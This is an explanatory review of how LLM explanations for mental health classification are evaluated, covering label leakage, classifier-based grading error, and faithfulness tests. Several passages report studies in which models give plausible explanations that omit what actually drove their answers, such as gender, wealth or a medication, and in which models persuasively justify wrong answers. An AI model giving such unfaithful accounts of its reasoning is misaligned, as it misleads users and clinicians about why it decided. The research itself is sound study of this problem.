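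Here Φ is the evaluator and Lₑ is its ordinary prediction loss on the version filled in for label e. The second term measures how much that loss would change if someone rescaled the evaluator's output by w. It is zero when no rescaling would help on any version, and λ sets how strongly this counts. The final score compares the evaluator with a baseline Θ that sees only the input:

RORA = average of [log pΦ(y | x, r) − log pΘ(y | x)]

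Jiang and colleagues tested all four measures on true-or-false questions, such as whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. The human explanation for that question is that he is a person, horses are bigger than people, and people can ride horses. The researchers then added "The answer is True" to such explanations, used that sentence alone, or restated the question as a claim. The measures have different scales, so scores can only be compared within a column.

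| Explanation | RORA | REV | LAS | Rationale quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reasons | 0.115 | −0.038 | 0.024 | 0.138 |
| Human reasons and stated answer | 0.119 | 0.145 | undefined | 0.406 |
| Question restated as a claim | 0.043 | −0.005 | 0.131 | 0.376 |
| Stated answer alone | 0.038 | 0.147 | undefined | 0.406 |

RORA is the only measure that gives the reasons nearly the same score whether or not the answer is stated, and gives a much lower score to the two explanations without reasons. It also ranked explanations by four language models in the same order as human judges did. For individual explanations, its correlation with the judges' scores was 0.36, modest but much better than REV's 0.05.

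Filling the gaps matters because blanks can reveal the label. In early experiments, Jiang and colleagues found that models could use the grammar around a blank to guess that it had contained a negation. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026), an audit of tests for medical AI, found that replacing diagnosis terms with a placeholder gave text classifiers a new cue. It also found that when case texts were written with hindsight, removing the names of diagnoses left most of the extra diagnostic signal in place. ChatGPT's label-conditioned explanations were similarly written with the label already known.

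RORA depends on settings chosen by the researcher. A threshold that is too high leaves leaking words in place, and with λ above about 100 the evaluator starts to discount useful content as well, so all scores fall towards zero. To help choose the settings for IMHI, a researcher could add a stated label to each expert-written explanation and look for settings that give the versions with and without the label about the same score. The method would also need a version of every explanation for every label, which for SWMH means about 174,000 training texts.

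Finding the words that leak the label would be harder in mental health text than in true-or-false questions on many subjects. In those questions, hardly any ordinary word is evidence for "True", so a word that predicts "True" is probably a leak. In depression detection, words such as "hopelessness" and "insomnia" predict the label because they name symptoms. The small classifier would mark them too, and the second model might replace "hopelessness" with "contentment" in the version for "No", so the evaluator would learn to ignore some of the best reasons.

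RORA would also not detect a leak that is only in the choice of reasons, as with the posts that fit both "work" and "finance". The evaluator's input includes the post and the explanation, which shows the reason ChatGPT chose, so the explanation would score well for information that came from the prompt. LAS and rationale quality have the same limitation.

### Withholding the explanation, and a label-only baseline

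Pruthi and colleagues avoid the problem of a stated answer at test time by providing explanations only during training, when a "student" model learns to imitate a "teacher". Explanations are good if they help the student predict the teacher's answers on new examples. In a test on film reviews, some explanations only encoded the answer, marking the first tenth of the words for a positive review and the next tenth for a negative one. A student trained on 1,000 reviews agreed with the teacher 91.5% of the time without explanations and 82.8% with these encoded answers. The best real explanations raised agreement to 93.9%.

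For IMHI, a researcher could train one model to predict labels from posts and another to produce both labels and explanations, then compare their label accuracy on new posts. The difference might be small. When Pruthi and colleagues trained a student model on two tasks in this way, using passages that people had highlighted, it gained 1.4 points with 1,200 reviews but did not improve with 600. The comparison would test whether explanations are useful for training, which is only indirect evidence that they support their labels.

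Withholding explanations at test time doesn't always prevent leakage either. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) gave LLMs examples of a classifier's predictions with explanations, then asked them to predict its answers on new texts without explanations. The LLMs mostly solved the classification task themselves. The classifier had mislabeled half of the test texts, so an LLM that always gave the correct answer would have scored 0.5. With no examples or explanations, the LLMs scored above 0.7 on several datasets, and explanations added little.

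An earlier version of this test tried to prevent such guessing by replacing the class names with codes such as "Class_0". Poché and colleagues showed that this creates a new leak. They added an "explanation" that was only the name of the predicted class, such as "surgeon", which reveals what the code stands for. It outperformed every other explanation of its type that they tested. Their LLMs had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason step by step, so stronger models might make more use of real explanations. Other recent work, such as *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), tests whether explanations help predict a model's answers to altered inputs.

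Poché and colleagues recommend including a label-only baseline in any test where explanations might reveal the label. For IMHI, this would take only one sentence per label, such as "The cause of the poster's stress is work." A measure that rates these sentences as highly as ChatGPT's explanations is not detecting reasons. No experiment is needed to show that the recovery score would fail this test, because a classifier trained on one fixed sentence per label would score 100.

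## Using the same classifier to grade a model's answers

Yang and colleagues also used their explanation-only classifiers to grade models on the IMHI benchmark, which has about 19,000 test questions. The model under test writes a free-text response to each question, and a classifier assigns the response a label. Yang and colleagues score these labels against the reference labels with weighted F1 and call the result "correctness".

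Grading the answers required a classifier because many models ignore the "Reasoning:" template. A short program could extract the text before that marker as the answer, but it would fail on responses without the marker, such as the one about ovarian cancer. The project's README on Ecosyste.ms includes such a program for responses that follow the template, but describes it as impractical for most LLMs.

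Label leakage helps here because the aim is to find out what the model answered. A response that ends by naming its label should be easy to grade, even if its reasons are poor.

### When the answer and the reasons disagree

Suppose we ask a model whether the writer of the invented post suffers from stress, and it responds, "No. The poster has lost shifts, cannot pay the rent and lies awake." A classifier that checks support should return "Yes", because the reasons indicate stress, and this would reveal the mismatch with the model's "No". A classifier that extracts the model's answer should return "No". The same classifier cannot do both, and its recovery score doesn't show which it does.

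Suppose a model answers "No", but its explanation supports "Yes", and the reference label is "Yes". If the classifier returns "Yes", the model gets credit for an answer it did not give. If the classifier returns "No", the response is counted as an ordinary mistake. In both cases, the results don't show that the answer and explanation contradict each other. A researcher could detect such contradictions by extracting the stated answer with a separate method and running the classifier on the explanation alone. Responses where the two labels disagree would be worth reading.

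The classifier also assigns one of the dataset's labels to every response, even a refusal or a response that only repeats the post, because it has no label for a missing answer. When a response only repeats the post, the classifier would in effect be classifying the post itself, and a correct label would count toward the tested model's score. *Leveraging LLMs for Mental Health* (2025), which includes MentaLLaMA among its models, instead counts failed classifications in a separate "Other" category.

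Without any examples in its prompt, LLaMA2-13B has a published weighted F1 of 36.3 on Dreaddit, well below the 53.5 of the smaller LLaMA2-7B. If two labels are equally common, giving the same answer every time earns about 33. LLaMA2-13B may have answered nearly every question the same way, or the classifier may have given nearly every response the same label because the text was unlike its training data. Reading 50 of the responses would probably show which happened.

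### Reading text from other models

The classifiers were trained on ChatGPT's explanations, and their reported accuracy is mostly for ChatGPT's text. Yang and colleagues report weighted F1 scores above 93.5% on the test explanations, while the README reports accuracies above 95%. Both can be right, because F1 and accuracy are different measures and the released classifiers may differ from those in the paper. Neither figure measures how often the classifiers misclassify explanations from GPT-4 or LLaMA2.

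Yang and colleagues expect the classifiers to label other models' explanations accurately because they did well on both ChatGPT's explanations and the expert-written set. The expert-written set is some evidence that the classifiers work on text ChatGPT didn't write, but it is small and follows the same template as ChatGPT's explanations.

The input may also have changed. In training, the classifiers received only the text after "Reasoning:". For grading, Yang and colleagues describe assigning a label to each "response", which could include the answer before that marker. The extra statement of the answer should help the classifiers, though little of their training text had that format.

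Misreadings probably affect some models more than others. The MentaLLaMA models and the fine-tuned versions of T5 and BART (two smaller text-generating models) learned to write from ChatGPT's explanations. Their responses should resemble the classifiers' training data more closely than GPT-4's or an untuned LLaMA2's.

### How misreadings change a score

Let a be the share of questions that a model answers correctly, and let e be the reader error, the share of its responses that the classifier misreads. In a yes/no task, a misread correct answer counts as wrong and a misread wrong answer counts as correct. If the classifier misreads both kinds equally often, the measured accuracy is

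m = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e.

If a model is right 85% of the time and the classifier misreads 5% of its answers, its measured accuracy is 0.85 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.05, or 81.5%. If the classifier misreads 15%, measured accuracy is 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15, or 74.5%. Two equally accurate models can appear seven points apart because one model's answers are harder for the classifier to read. A model that is right 88% of the time but has 15% of its answers misread would have a measured accuracy of 76.6%, almost five points below the less accurate model with 5% misread.

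The formula can be rearranged as

m − ½ = (1 − 2e)(a − ½).

Reader error pulls every score towards 50%. If the error rate, e, is the same for all models, the gaps between their scores shrink by 10% when e is 0.05 and by 30% when e is 0.15. The models' order can change only if e differs between them.

With more labels, a misread wrong answer is seldom counted as correct, so reader error lowers measured accuracy more. In a nine-label task such as SAD, if misreadings are spread evenly across the other eight labels, the 85% model would score 80.8% with 5% reader error and 72.5% with 15%.

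These figures also hold only if the classifier is equally likely to misread right and wrong answers. In the yes/no task, a classifier that misreads 5% of responses could lower the score from 85% to 80% if it misreads only correct answers, or raise it to 90% if it misreads only wrong ones. The score could plausibly rise if the classifier relies on symptoms that the response quotes from the post. A model that wrongly answers "No" while listing signs of depression might then often get credit for "Yes".

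### The gaps in the published results

The next table applies the first formula to pairs of published scores on yes/no tasks. It treats weighted F1 as accuracy and assumes 5% reader error for the higher-scoring model. The last column shows how high reader error would have to be for the lower-scoring model to produce the whole gap if both models were equally accurate.

| Dataset | Higher score | Lower score | Gap | Reader error needed |
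|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR (depression) | MentaLLaMA-chat-13B, 85.7 | MentaLLaMA-chat-7B, 84.0 | 1.7 | 7% |
| DR (depression) | ChatGPT with examples, 84.2 | GPT-4 with examples, 82.0 | 2.2 | 8% |
| Dreaddit (stress) | MentaLLaMA-chat-13B, 75.8 | MentaLLaMA-7B, 71.7 | 4.1 | 12% |
| DR (depression) | MentaLLaMA-chat-13B, 85.7 | MentaLLaMA-7B, 76.1 | 9.5 | 17% |
| Loneliness | GPT-4 with examples, 72.9 | ChatGPT with examples, 58.8 | 14.1 | 33% |

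Classifier errors could easily account for the first two gaps. Six text-generating models score between 83.95 and 85.68 on DR, a spread equal to about seven of the 405 test posts, so their order means very little. Classifier errors could not so easily explain the loneliness gap, because the classifier would have to misclassify a third of ChatGPT's responses, even though it was trained on ChatGPT's text.

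Yang and colleagues find no clear advantage for GPT-4 over ChatGPT on most datasets, and they cite this, along with cost, as a reason for using ChatGPT to generate IMHI. Each model leads on five of the ten datasets, but four of ChatGPT's five leads are below 3.5 points. If the classifiers graded both models, ChatGPT also had an advantage because they were trained on text it wrote. GPT-4's true results may therefore be somewhat better than its reported scores.

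Reader error also distorts comparisons with models that generate no text. BERT and its relatives output a label directly, so there is nothing to misread. On DR, MentalRoBERTa scores 94.2 and MentaLLaMA-chat-13B 85.7. Correcting the second score for 5% reader error, with

a = (m − e) / (1 − 2e),

gives 89.6 and halves the gap. Yang and colleagues' claim that their best model approaches the strongest classifiers may therefore be too modest, provided the misreadings are random.

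The problem also affects comparisons in other papers. *mhGPT* (Kim, Hwa and Rahman, 2024) presents a smaller model with added layers that output labels directly, and compares its scores with MentaLLaMA's published ones. The paper reports that the model beats at least one MentaLLaMA model on every shared dataset. On MultiWD, it beats only MentaLLaMA-7B, by 70.3 to 68.4. With the same correction for 5% reader error, MentaLLaMA-7B would score 70.5, and mhGPT would no longer lead. On SAD, mhGPT leads the same model by nearly eight points, so that result is much safer.

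Yang and colleagues also tested MentaLLaMA-chat-13B on unfamiliar tasks. They retrained it without four of the datasets and compared it with ChatGPT, which had no examples in its prompt. On T-SID, MentaLLaMA scored 70.7 and ChatGPT 33.3, again far too large a gap to blame on misread answers. On Dreaddit, the scores were 71.98 and 71.79, a difference of less than one post in 414, yet Yang and colleagues count Dreaddit among the three datasets on which MentaLLaMA wins.

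### Other ways to read an answer

The simplest alternative is to ask the model to answer in a fixed format and search its response for that format. How well this works depends on the model and the search patterns. *xFinder* (Yu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) found that the best pattern-matching system it tested extracted the right answer from only 74.38% of responses. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 80.3%, 77.0% or 2.2% on the same mathematics benchmark, depending on which evaluation software extracted its answers.

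Newer models follow formats more reliably. In *ABCD* (2026), the main patterns matched about 98% of the outputs from most models on a multiple-choice test. The exceptions were two DeepSeek models, for which the first pattern matched 70–80% of outputs. Failures in pattern matching are also usually easy to detect, because the program finds no match, so researchers can report how many answers are missing. *ABCD* instead picks a random answer when a model gives none, which keeps the number of scored questions constant but mixes missing answers with wrong ones.

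A prompt can also request separate fields. *Between Help and Harm* (2025), a study of how LLMs handle mental health crises, asks for a structured object with one field for the label and another for a brief explanation. A program can then read the label without interpreting any prose. If the explanation supports a different label, the output keeps both for a separate check. However, changing the format can change a model's answers, so researchers should use the same format for every model they compare.

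For free text, an extractor trained on responses from many models is a better choice than one trained only on ChatGPT's. Yu and colleagues trained theirs, called xFinder, on the responses of ten LLMs to eight kinds of task. It receives the question, the permitted answers and the response, and it can return "no valid answer". On responses to eleven new tasks, the smallest version extracted the right answer 93.42% of the time. That is close to the 93.5% reported for the IMHI classifiers, but it is much stronger evidence because the tasks were unfamiliar. xFinder would still need to be tested on mental health responses, since a sentence such as "some signs of depression are present, but not enough" is harder to interpret than a chosen letter.

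Yu and colleagues also have a rule for responses that contain several candidate answers. If the response reasons step by step, they use the answer that follows the reasoning, and otherwise they count the response as having no valid answer. Another rule might suit mental health better, but any explicit rule lets readers know how contradictions were scored.

Whatever method researchers use, they can measure its error by reading a sample of each model's responses. A person only has to note which answer each response gives, which takes less time than judging its reasons. Yang and colleagues' main comparison includes eleven text-generating models, so reading 100 responses from each on one dataset would take about nine hours at 30 seconds per response. If the classifier misread 5 of a model's 100 responses, the 95% interval for its error rate on that model would be about 2% to 11%, and if it misread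 15, about 9% to 23%. These intervals are narrow enough to detect a serious problem but too wide to rank models two points apart. The sample would also show whether the classifier misreads "Yes" more often than "No", in which case the correction needs a separate error rate for each.

Later mental health work has mostly used fixed answer formats and scored labels and explanations separately. Zhai and colleagues, for example, score the categories that models predict and have experts rate the explanations. They do not describe using their explanation-only classifier to grade models.

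In *MiraMind*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2025), a team that includes four of the six MentaLLaMA researchers, reuse SWMH and T-SID with standardised prompts and answer formats. They score the final answer against the label and have an LLM judge the reasoning, after checking that judge on 100 responses annotated by two trained evaluators. They score contradictions within the reasoning separately.

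On T-SID, Llama 3.1 8B scores 75.8 in *MiraMind*, while GPT-4 scored 40.5 on the IMHI benchmark. The test sets are similar in size, with 942 and 959 tweets. Newer models, different prompts, a different version of F1 and misreadings by the T-SID classifier could contribute to the gap. Running that classifier on the *MiraMind* responses, where the final answers are already known, would show how much its misreadings contribute.

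## Does a recoverable label show how the model decided?

People who ask a model to explain a label often want to know what led the model to choose it. Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation faithful if it reports this accurately, and plausible if it merely convinces readers. The recovery score cannot distinguish the two because its calculation uses no information about how the model produced the label.

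### Reasons for someone else's decision

The explanations in IMHI and C-IMHI are label-conditioned, meaning that ChatGPT was given each label and wrote reasons for it, so a reader can judge them only as justifications. They can't be faithful to the thinking of the Dreaddit crowd workers, because ChatGPT had no record of how those workers reached their labels. They can't be faithful to a decision of ChatGPT's own either, because it didn't choose the labels.

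However, ChatGPT might have given the same reasons if it had chosen the label itself. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) tests this idea on models that judge how persuasive an image is. The same model wrote two explanations, one with the correct label in the prompt and one after choosing a label itself. The two explanations were about 92% similar on two automatic measures of meaning. The paper concludes that supplying the label may have little influence when the model would have chosen the correct one anyway.

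That condition often fails in IMHI. ChatGPT scored 44.5 on CAMS without the label, so it would have chosen a different cause for many of those posts. Automatically measured similarity is also a weak standard, because two texts about the same post tend to resemble each other. Explanations of the post about the rent would mention both the shifts and the money whether the label was "work" or "finance". Even two identical explanations could be rationalisations that the model wrote after the label was fixed.

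The objection also applies to models that choose their own labels, such as MentaLLaMA and MentalGLM. These models learned to explain from explanations written for labels already given, so their training data included good justifications for each label but no examples of a model correctly reporting the cause of its own answer. Wiegreffe and colleagues warn that a large model trained both to label and to imitate explanations could learn to do both well without using shared information.

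### Sufficient, necessary or neither

Suppose a depression detector has two parts. The first answers "Yes" if a post has more than 150 words and "No" otherwise. The second, ChatGPT, is given the post and the answer and writes the best reasons it can find for that answer. Most posts in a depression dataset contain something to cite for either answer, so a classifier could recover nearly every label from the explanations. But none of the explanations would mention length, so all of them would be unfaithful. A high recovery score is therefore not enough to show that explanations are faithful.

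*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) states that a check on an explanation must be able to refute it. It cites earlier work on explanation methods whose output stays the same after someone randomises the model's weights. Such methods can't be explaining the model. The two-part detector has the same defect, because if its first part gave random answers, ChatGPT would still write reasons for them, and the recovery score might not fall.

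Jacovi and Goldberg add that tests of faithfulness should not rely on a dataset's correct labels, because a model's wrong answers need explaining as much as its right ones. The IMHI classifiers learn from those labels, though Yang and colleagues and Zhai and colleagues claim only that their scores measure consistency. Other mental health research uses "faithfulness" more loosely. *A Gold Standard Dataset and Evaluation Framework for Depression Detection and Explanation* (2025) uses it to mean that a model's explanation matches clinical reasoning, but a model could give such an explanation while deciding on some other basis.

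It is harder to settle whether recovery is necessary for faithfulness. Wiegreffe and colleagues treat an association between label and explanation as a necessary property of a faithful explanation, and Chan and colleagues call consistency a prerequisite. This is reasonable up to a point, since if a model answers "Yes" for depression but lists only signs of good health, those signs can hardly be the reason for its answer.

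But a particular classifier can also fail on a faithful explanation. Suppose a model usually responds to symptoms, but labels one post "Yes" because its writer mentions using a throwaway account. A faithful explanation would mention the account. A classifier trained on explanations about sleep and hopelessness would not have learned to connect throwaway accounts with "Yes" and might well answer "No", which would lower the score even though the explanation was accurate. If the model used this cue often and always reported it, the classifier would learn the connection, so the problem mainly affects unusual reasons, which are also the ones a developer would most want to discover.

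Wiegreffe and colleagues tested whether answers and explanations are linked inside the model. They took versions of T5 that produce both together and added random noise to the numerical form of each question. If the answer changed while the explanation stayed sound, or the reverse, separate processes would probably be producing them. Both withstood light noise and failed at about the same noise level. For the question about eating a hamburger with friends, T5 still answered "have fun" with a fitting explanation at a noise variance of 15. At 20, neither its answer nor its explanation was usable.

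Wiegreffe and colleagues also hid the words that mattered most to the answer, and this hurt the explanations more than hiding random words did. Likewise, hiding the words that mattered most to the explanation hurt the answers more. They call these results a sanity check, which is fair, because a model that picked an answer for a bad reason and then wrote an explanation to suit it could pass both tests.

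Plausibility might still be a rough guide to faithfulness when researchers compare models. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) measured faithfulness by altering models' internal activity and used GPT-4o to rate how good the explanations were. Models with better-rated explanations tended to have more faithful ones, though the paper urges caution because it compared few models. A correlation across models also wouldn't help a clinician decide whether to believe a particular explanation of a post.

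### One post and two diagnoses

Two coherent explanations can lead to different labels, as they did for one post in Zhai and colleagues' paper. The post's writer believes that everyone who loves them will leave. They say that even a dog finds them tiring, but make exceptions for their father, from whom they hide all their feelings, and their mother, who has begun to read about depression. The reference label is "fortune teller error".

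GPT-4 output the label "overgeneralization", with the explanation that the writer had extended a few bad experiences, including the one with the dog, to everyone in their life. GLM-4-plus, another general model, output the same label and a similar explanation. MentalGLM output "fortune teller error", with the explanation that the writer was predicting a bleak future without evidence. Both labels fit the sentence "everyone who loves me will leave me", which is both a generalisation and a prediction.

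A classifier that sees only the explanations would very probably recover both labels, because each explanation names its label and gives a textbook reason for it. This would correctly indicate that each explanation supports its label, but it wouldn't show which label to prefer or why the models disagreed. Zhai and colleagues consider MentalGLM's analysis deeper and more accurate, which they can judge from the text. But the text doesn't show that MentalGLM chose its label by noticing a prediction. MentalGLM had trained on 2,043 posts from the same source, and might have learned that posts with this tone usually carry this label.

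Changing the sentence to "Everyone who loved me has left me" could separate these possibilities, because it is still a generalisation but no longer a prediction. If the prediction was the reason for MentalGLM's answer, the edit should make "fortune teller error" less likely, provided nothing else in the post looks like a prediction. If the label never changed across many such edits, the explanation would be misleading, however well it supported the label.

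### Explaining the wrong label on purpose

The two-part detector suggests a test of how informative a high recovery score is. Researchers could give ChatGPT posts with deliberately wrong labels, ask for explanations in the usual format and run the existing classifier on them. For the post about the rent and the label "No", ChatGPT might write, "The poster is employed, is working out a budget and has a supportive sister." A classifier trained on ordinary IMHI explanations would probably return "No".

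The useful figure is the share of wrong labels that the classifier recovers. Suppose it recovers 94% of the true labels and 90% of the wrong ones. The score would then mostly reflect ChatGPT's ability to argue for whatever label it receives, and recovering a label would be little evidence that the stated reasons had led to it. If the classifier recovered only 30% of the wrong labels, the posts would be limiting what ChatGPT could argue. ChatGPT's responses sometimes reject the given label as wrong, so researchers would have to count those responses separately. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Zhai and colleagues report such a test.

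*LIREx* (2020), like Kumar and Talukdar's system, generates an explanation for each of the three possible labels of a sentence pair. In its experiments, the generator produced more spurious explanations when its input included the label. A separate component selects the words on which to base each explanation. When nothing in the pair supported the assigned label, this component tended to select words related to the true one. If the generator received only those words, it could write a reasonable explanation, but a classifier would presumably infer the true label from it. ChatGPT's prompt includes the label, so it is more comparable to the generator that received the label. That generator was built on GPT-2, which is far weaker than ChatGPT and may have been worse at justifying a wrong label.

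*LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (2024) asked stronger models to explain wrong answers and had people rate how convinced they were before and after reading the explanations. The explanations could make wrong answers more convincing. More than 90% of those for sentence-pair problems reframed the problem to some extent, and more than 60% of those for commonsense questions presented the facts selectively. Selecting facts would be especially easy with a long personal post, which usually contains some distress and some sign of coping.

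If the classifier rarely recovered wrong labels from their explanations, that would be encouraging evidence about support, but it would not show that the explanations reflect how the model decided. ChatGPT might just be bad at defending certain labels. To find out what caused an answer, researchers have to change a possible cause and see whether the answer changes.

### Changing what the explanation cites

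In a simple test of whether an explanation shows how the model decided, researchers ask the model which word mattered most, remove that word and check whether the answer changes. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) ran this test on two sizes of the Tulu-2 model in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, using tweets, sentence pairs and news articles. Removing the named word changed the answer in only 12% to 25% of cases.

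This result looks worse than it is, because removing any single word often leaves the answer unchanged. Doi and colleagues also measured which word most influenced each answer. In a sample of 1,000 tweets, removing that word changed the answer 34% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. Removing the words the models had named changed it 12% and 13% of the time, which is a little over a third as often for the smaller model and a little under half as often for the larger one. Training on the measured words raised the scores in five of six cases, which suggests that training can improve this limited kind of faithfulness.

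Other tests add a possible cause of the model's answer instead of removing one. In an early and influential version from 2023, Turpin and colleagues took ambiguous questions about two people from a test of social bias and added weak evidence that made one person a slightly more plausible choice. Some models chose by stereotype but cited the added evidence in their explanations without mentioning the stereotype. They also found that explanations can hide a model's tendency to agree with an answer the user suggests.

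In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. It chose the woman in 74 of 100 trials, citing skills, character and age. When they swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it chose the 54-year-old, now the woman, 70% of the time. None of its explanations in either version mentioned gender.

Tests with planted cues can detect only the influences that researchers think to plant. They also become less useful as models stop following the cues, because there is then no influence for an explanation to leave out. Matton and colleagues therefore developed a more general, three-step method that examines all the main facts in a question, which they call concepts.

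1. An LLM lists the concepts in question x and writes edited versions in which one concept C is missing or has a different value c′. The model under test answers each version many times. The causal effect of C is the average change in its distribution of answers Y:

   CE(x, C) = average over c′ of KL( P(Y | x with c′) ‖ P(Y | x) )

   KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart.

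2. The LLM reads the explanations and records how often they imply that C influenced the answer. This rate, averaged over the original and edited questions, is the explanation-implied effect, EE(x, C).

3. Faithfulness is the correlation between CE and EE across the concepts in the question. It is close to 1 if the explanations mostly cite what changes the answer, and negative if they mostly cite what doesn't.

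The study tested three models from 2023 and 2024 on 30 social bias questions and 30 medical exam questions, with 50 responses to each version. The brackets show 90% credible intervals.

| Model | Social bias questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 [0.42, 1.00] | 0.50 [0.18, 0.77] |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 [0.24, 0.86] | 0.34 [0.05, 0.65] |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 [0.28, 0.91] | 0.30 [0.01, 0.59] |

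All six scores are positive, so the explanations carry some information about what drove the answers. The intervals are too wide to rank the models. The individual questions are more informative than the averages. One describes a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asks who is incompetent. GPT-4o nearly always answered that this was undetermined, and its explanations cited the men's tasks every time. The tasks had almost no effect on its answers (0.03). The men's wealth had a large effect (0.64), but the explanations never cited it. When the wealth was removed from the question, GPT-4o often picked the man who had asked for help. Matton and colleagues suggest that safety training had made GPT-4o avoid judging people by social group. That may be good behaviour, but it was not the reason GPT-4o gave.

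In a medical question closer to mental health, the model has to choose the best long-term treatment for a 19-year-old woman with signs of anorexia who collapses at cheerleading practice, insists that she is fat, and refuses fluids and meals. Claude's explanations almost always cited her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, which had effects of 0.07 and 0.10. They never mentioned that she arrived alert and oriented, the concept with the largest effect (0.32). Claude's faithfulness score for the question was −0.27, with an interval from −0.75 to 0.22. An explanation based on vital signs and refused meals could still support the chosen treatment, and a classifier might easily recover the answer from it.

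Smaller models can do worse. AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, asked four open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters to predict bankruptcies and other financial outcomes. They also asked each model whether a given feature would push its prediction up, down or neither way. Average agreement between the replies and the features' measured effects ranged from 25% to 57%, where guessing would give 33%. But the models predicted the outcomes only slightly better than chance, so they may not have used the features consistently. The questions were also about features in general, not the reasons for a particular decision, so these figures are only indirect evidence about explanations of single posts.

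### Predicting the answer to a different post

If an explanation reveals how a model decides, it should help an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions. This property is called counterfactual simulatability. To test it, an observer sees a question, the model's answer and a slightly different question, then predicts the model's answer to the second question, with or without the explanation for the first answer. Hase and colleagues' leakage-adjusted score has to correct for explanations that state the answer, but in this test the observer already knows the first answer with or without the explanation, so repeating it doesn't help.

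Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran this test on 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They turned records from seven datasets, such as patients' risk factors for heart disease, into short descriptions. They then paired each description with a real one that differed in at most two features. Five models, most of them also among the 18, acted as observers for 7,000 pairs. The score, normalized simulatability gain, is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

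NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an observer improves from 70% to 80%, NSG is 0.10 / 0.30, or 33%.

Every model's explanations helped, with NSG ranging from 11% to 37%, or 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy. A perfect score was impossible because models don't always give the same answer twice. Even an observer who knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would have reached an NSG of only 78%, compared with 36% using its explanations. Average NSG varied by subject, from 6% for moral dilemmas to 43% for diabetes.

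In about 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 let the car continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. An explanation-only classifier would easily have recovered "continue" from the first explanation.

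Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. NSG fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, so the substitutes provided roughly 90% of the benefit. The small advantage of the original explanations is evidence that a model's explanations contain some information about its decisions that other models' explanations lack. The other 90% may arise because models decide in similar ways, so that one model's explanation describes another's decision fairly well, or because any sensible explanation helps an observer guess what a sensible model would do. If the second possibility holds for mental health labels, a good label-conditioned explanation could also help people predict a model that had no part in writing it.

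*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) used both people and LLMs as observers. The study started with yes/no questions such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" and changed them in seven ways, for example by replacing a key term or adding a fact. With explanations, the accuracy of a weaker LLM observer rose by about 31 points and that of a stronger one by about 15. Some of this gain may come from observers being more willing to answer. Without explanations, the weaker observer was right only 40.5% of the time on one set of questions, which is below chance, probably because it often declined to guess.

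The 28 human participants gained much less. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, about 15 more correct predictions in 700, while their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. They saw the explanation only on a second look at each question, so some of both increases may come from the extra chance to think. Even so, the gap between confidence and accuracy matters for anyone who would show explanations to clinicians. Some participants abandoned a correct prediction because of a persuasive detail that had no bearing on the model's next answer. Hong and Roth find the explanations useful for prediction but do not claim that they are faithful.

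Chan and colleagues point out that using another model as the observer assumes it reasons enough like the model under test. If the observer misses a subtle but accurate explanation, that explanation will look useless. Using several observers, as Mayne and colleagues do, reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

### A trial on a depression post

Matton and colleagues' method would suit a model that labels posts for depression. Take another invented post:

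> I started sertraline in March. I sleep about three hours a night, and I've stopped going to choir, which used to be the best part of my week. My girlfriend moved out in spring.

The model under test has to choose its own label, so ChatGPT with the IMHI prompt would be unsuitable because the prompt already contains the label. MentalGLM or MentaLLaMA would work, since both give a label before they explain it.

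The post has four main concepts. A researcher writes four edited versions, each with one concept removed, and collects 50 responses to each version and to the original. The results might look like this, counting citations only in the explanations of the original post:

| Removed from the post | "Yes" answers out of 50 | Causal effect | Explanations citing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45 | | |
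| Sertraline | 20 | 0.75 | 2 |
| Short nights | 42 | 0.02 | 48 |
| Giving up choir | 40 | 0.04 | 45 |
| Girlfriend leaving | 44 | 0.00 | 15 |

For sertraline, the share of "Yes" answers falls from 0.9 to 0.4, so the effect is 0.4 ln(0.4/0.9) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.1) = 0.75. The correlation between the last two columns is −0.73. The explanations focus on sleep and choir, but the answer depends mostly on the medication. A classifier that sees only the explanations would recover "Yes" from nearly all of them, because lost sleep and lost interest are standard signs of depression.

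The medication is a reasonable basis for the label because people take sertraline for depression, although doctors also prescribe it for anxiety and other conditions. But the explanation leaves it out, so a clinician would think the model had relied on symptoms when it had mainly relied on a prescription. The clinician might then trust the model too much on posts by people who have never seen a doctor.

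A difference as small as 45 versus 42 "Yes" answers could easily be chance, and a correlation based on four concepts is unstable. Matton and colleagues deal with this by pooling information across all the questions in a dataset. For 30 posts like this one, the researcher would need 7,500 responses, which a model of MentalGLM's size can generate with modest compute.

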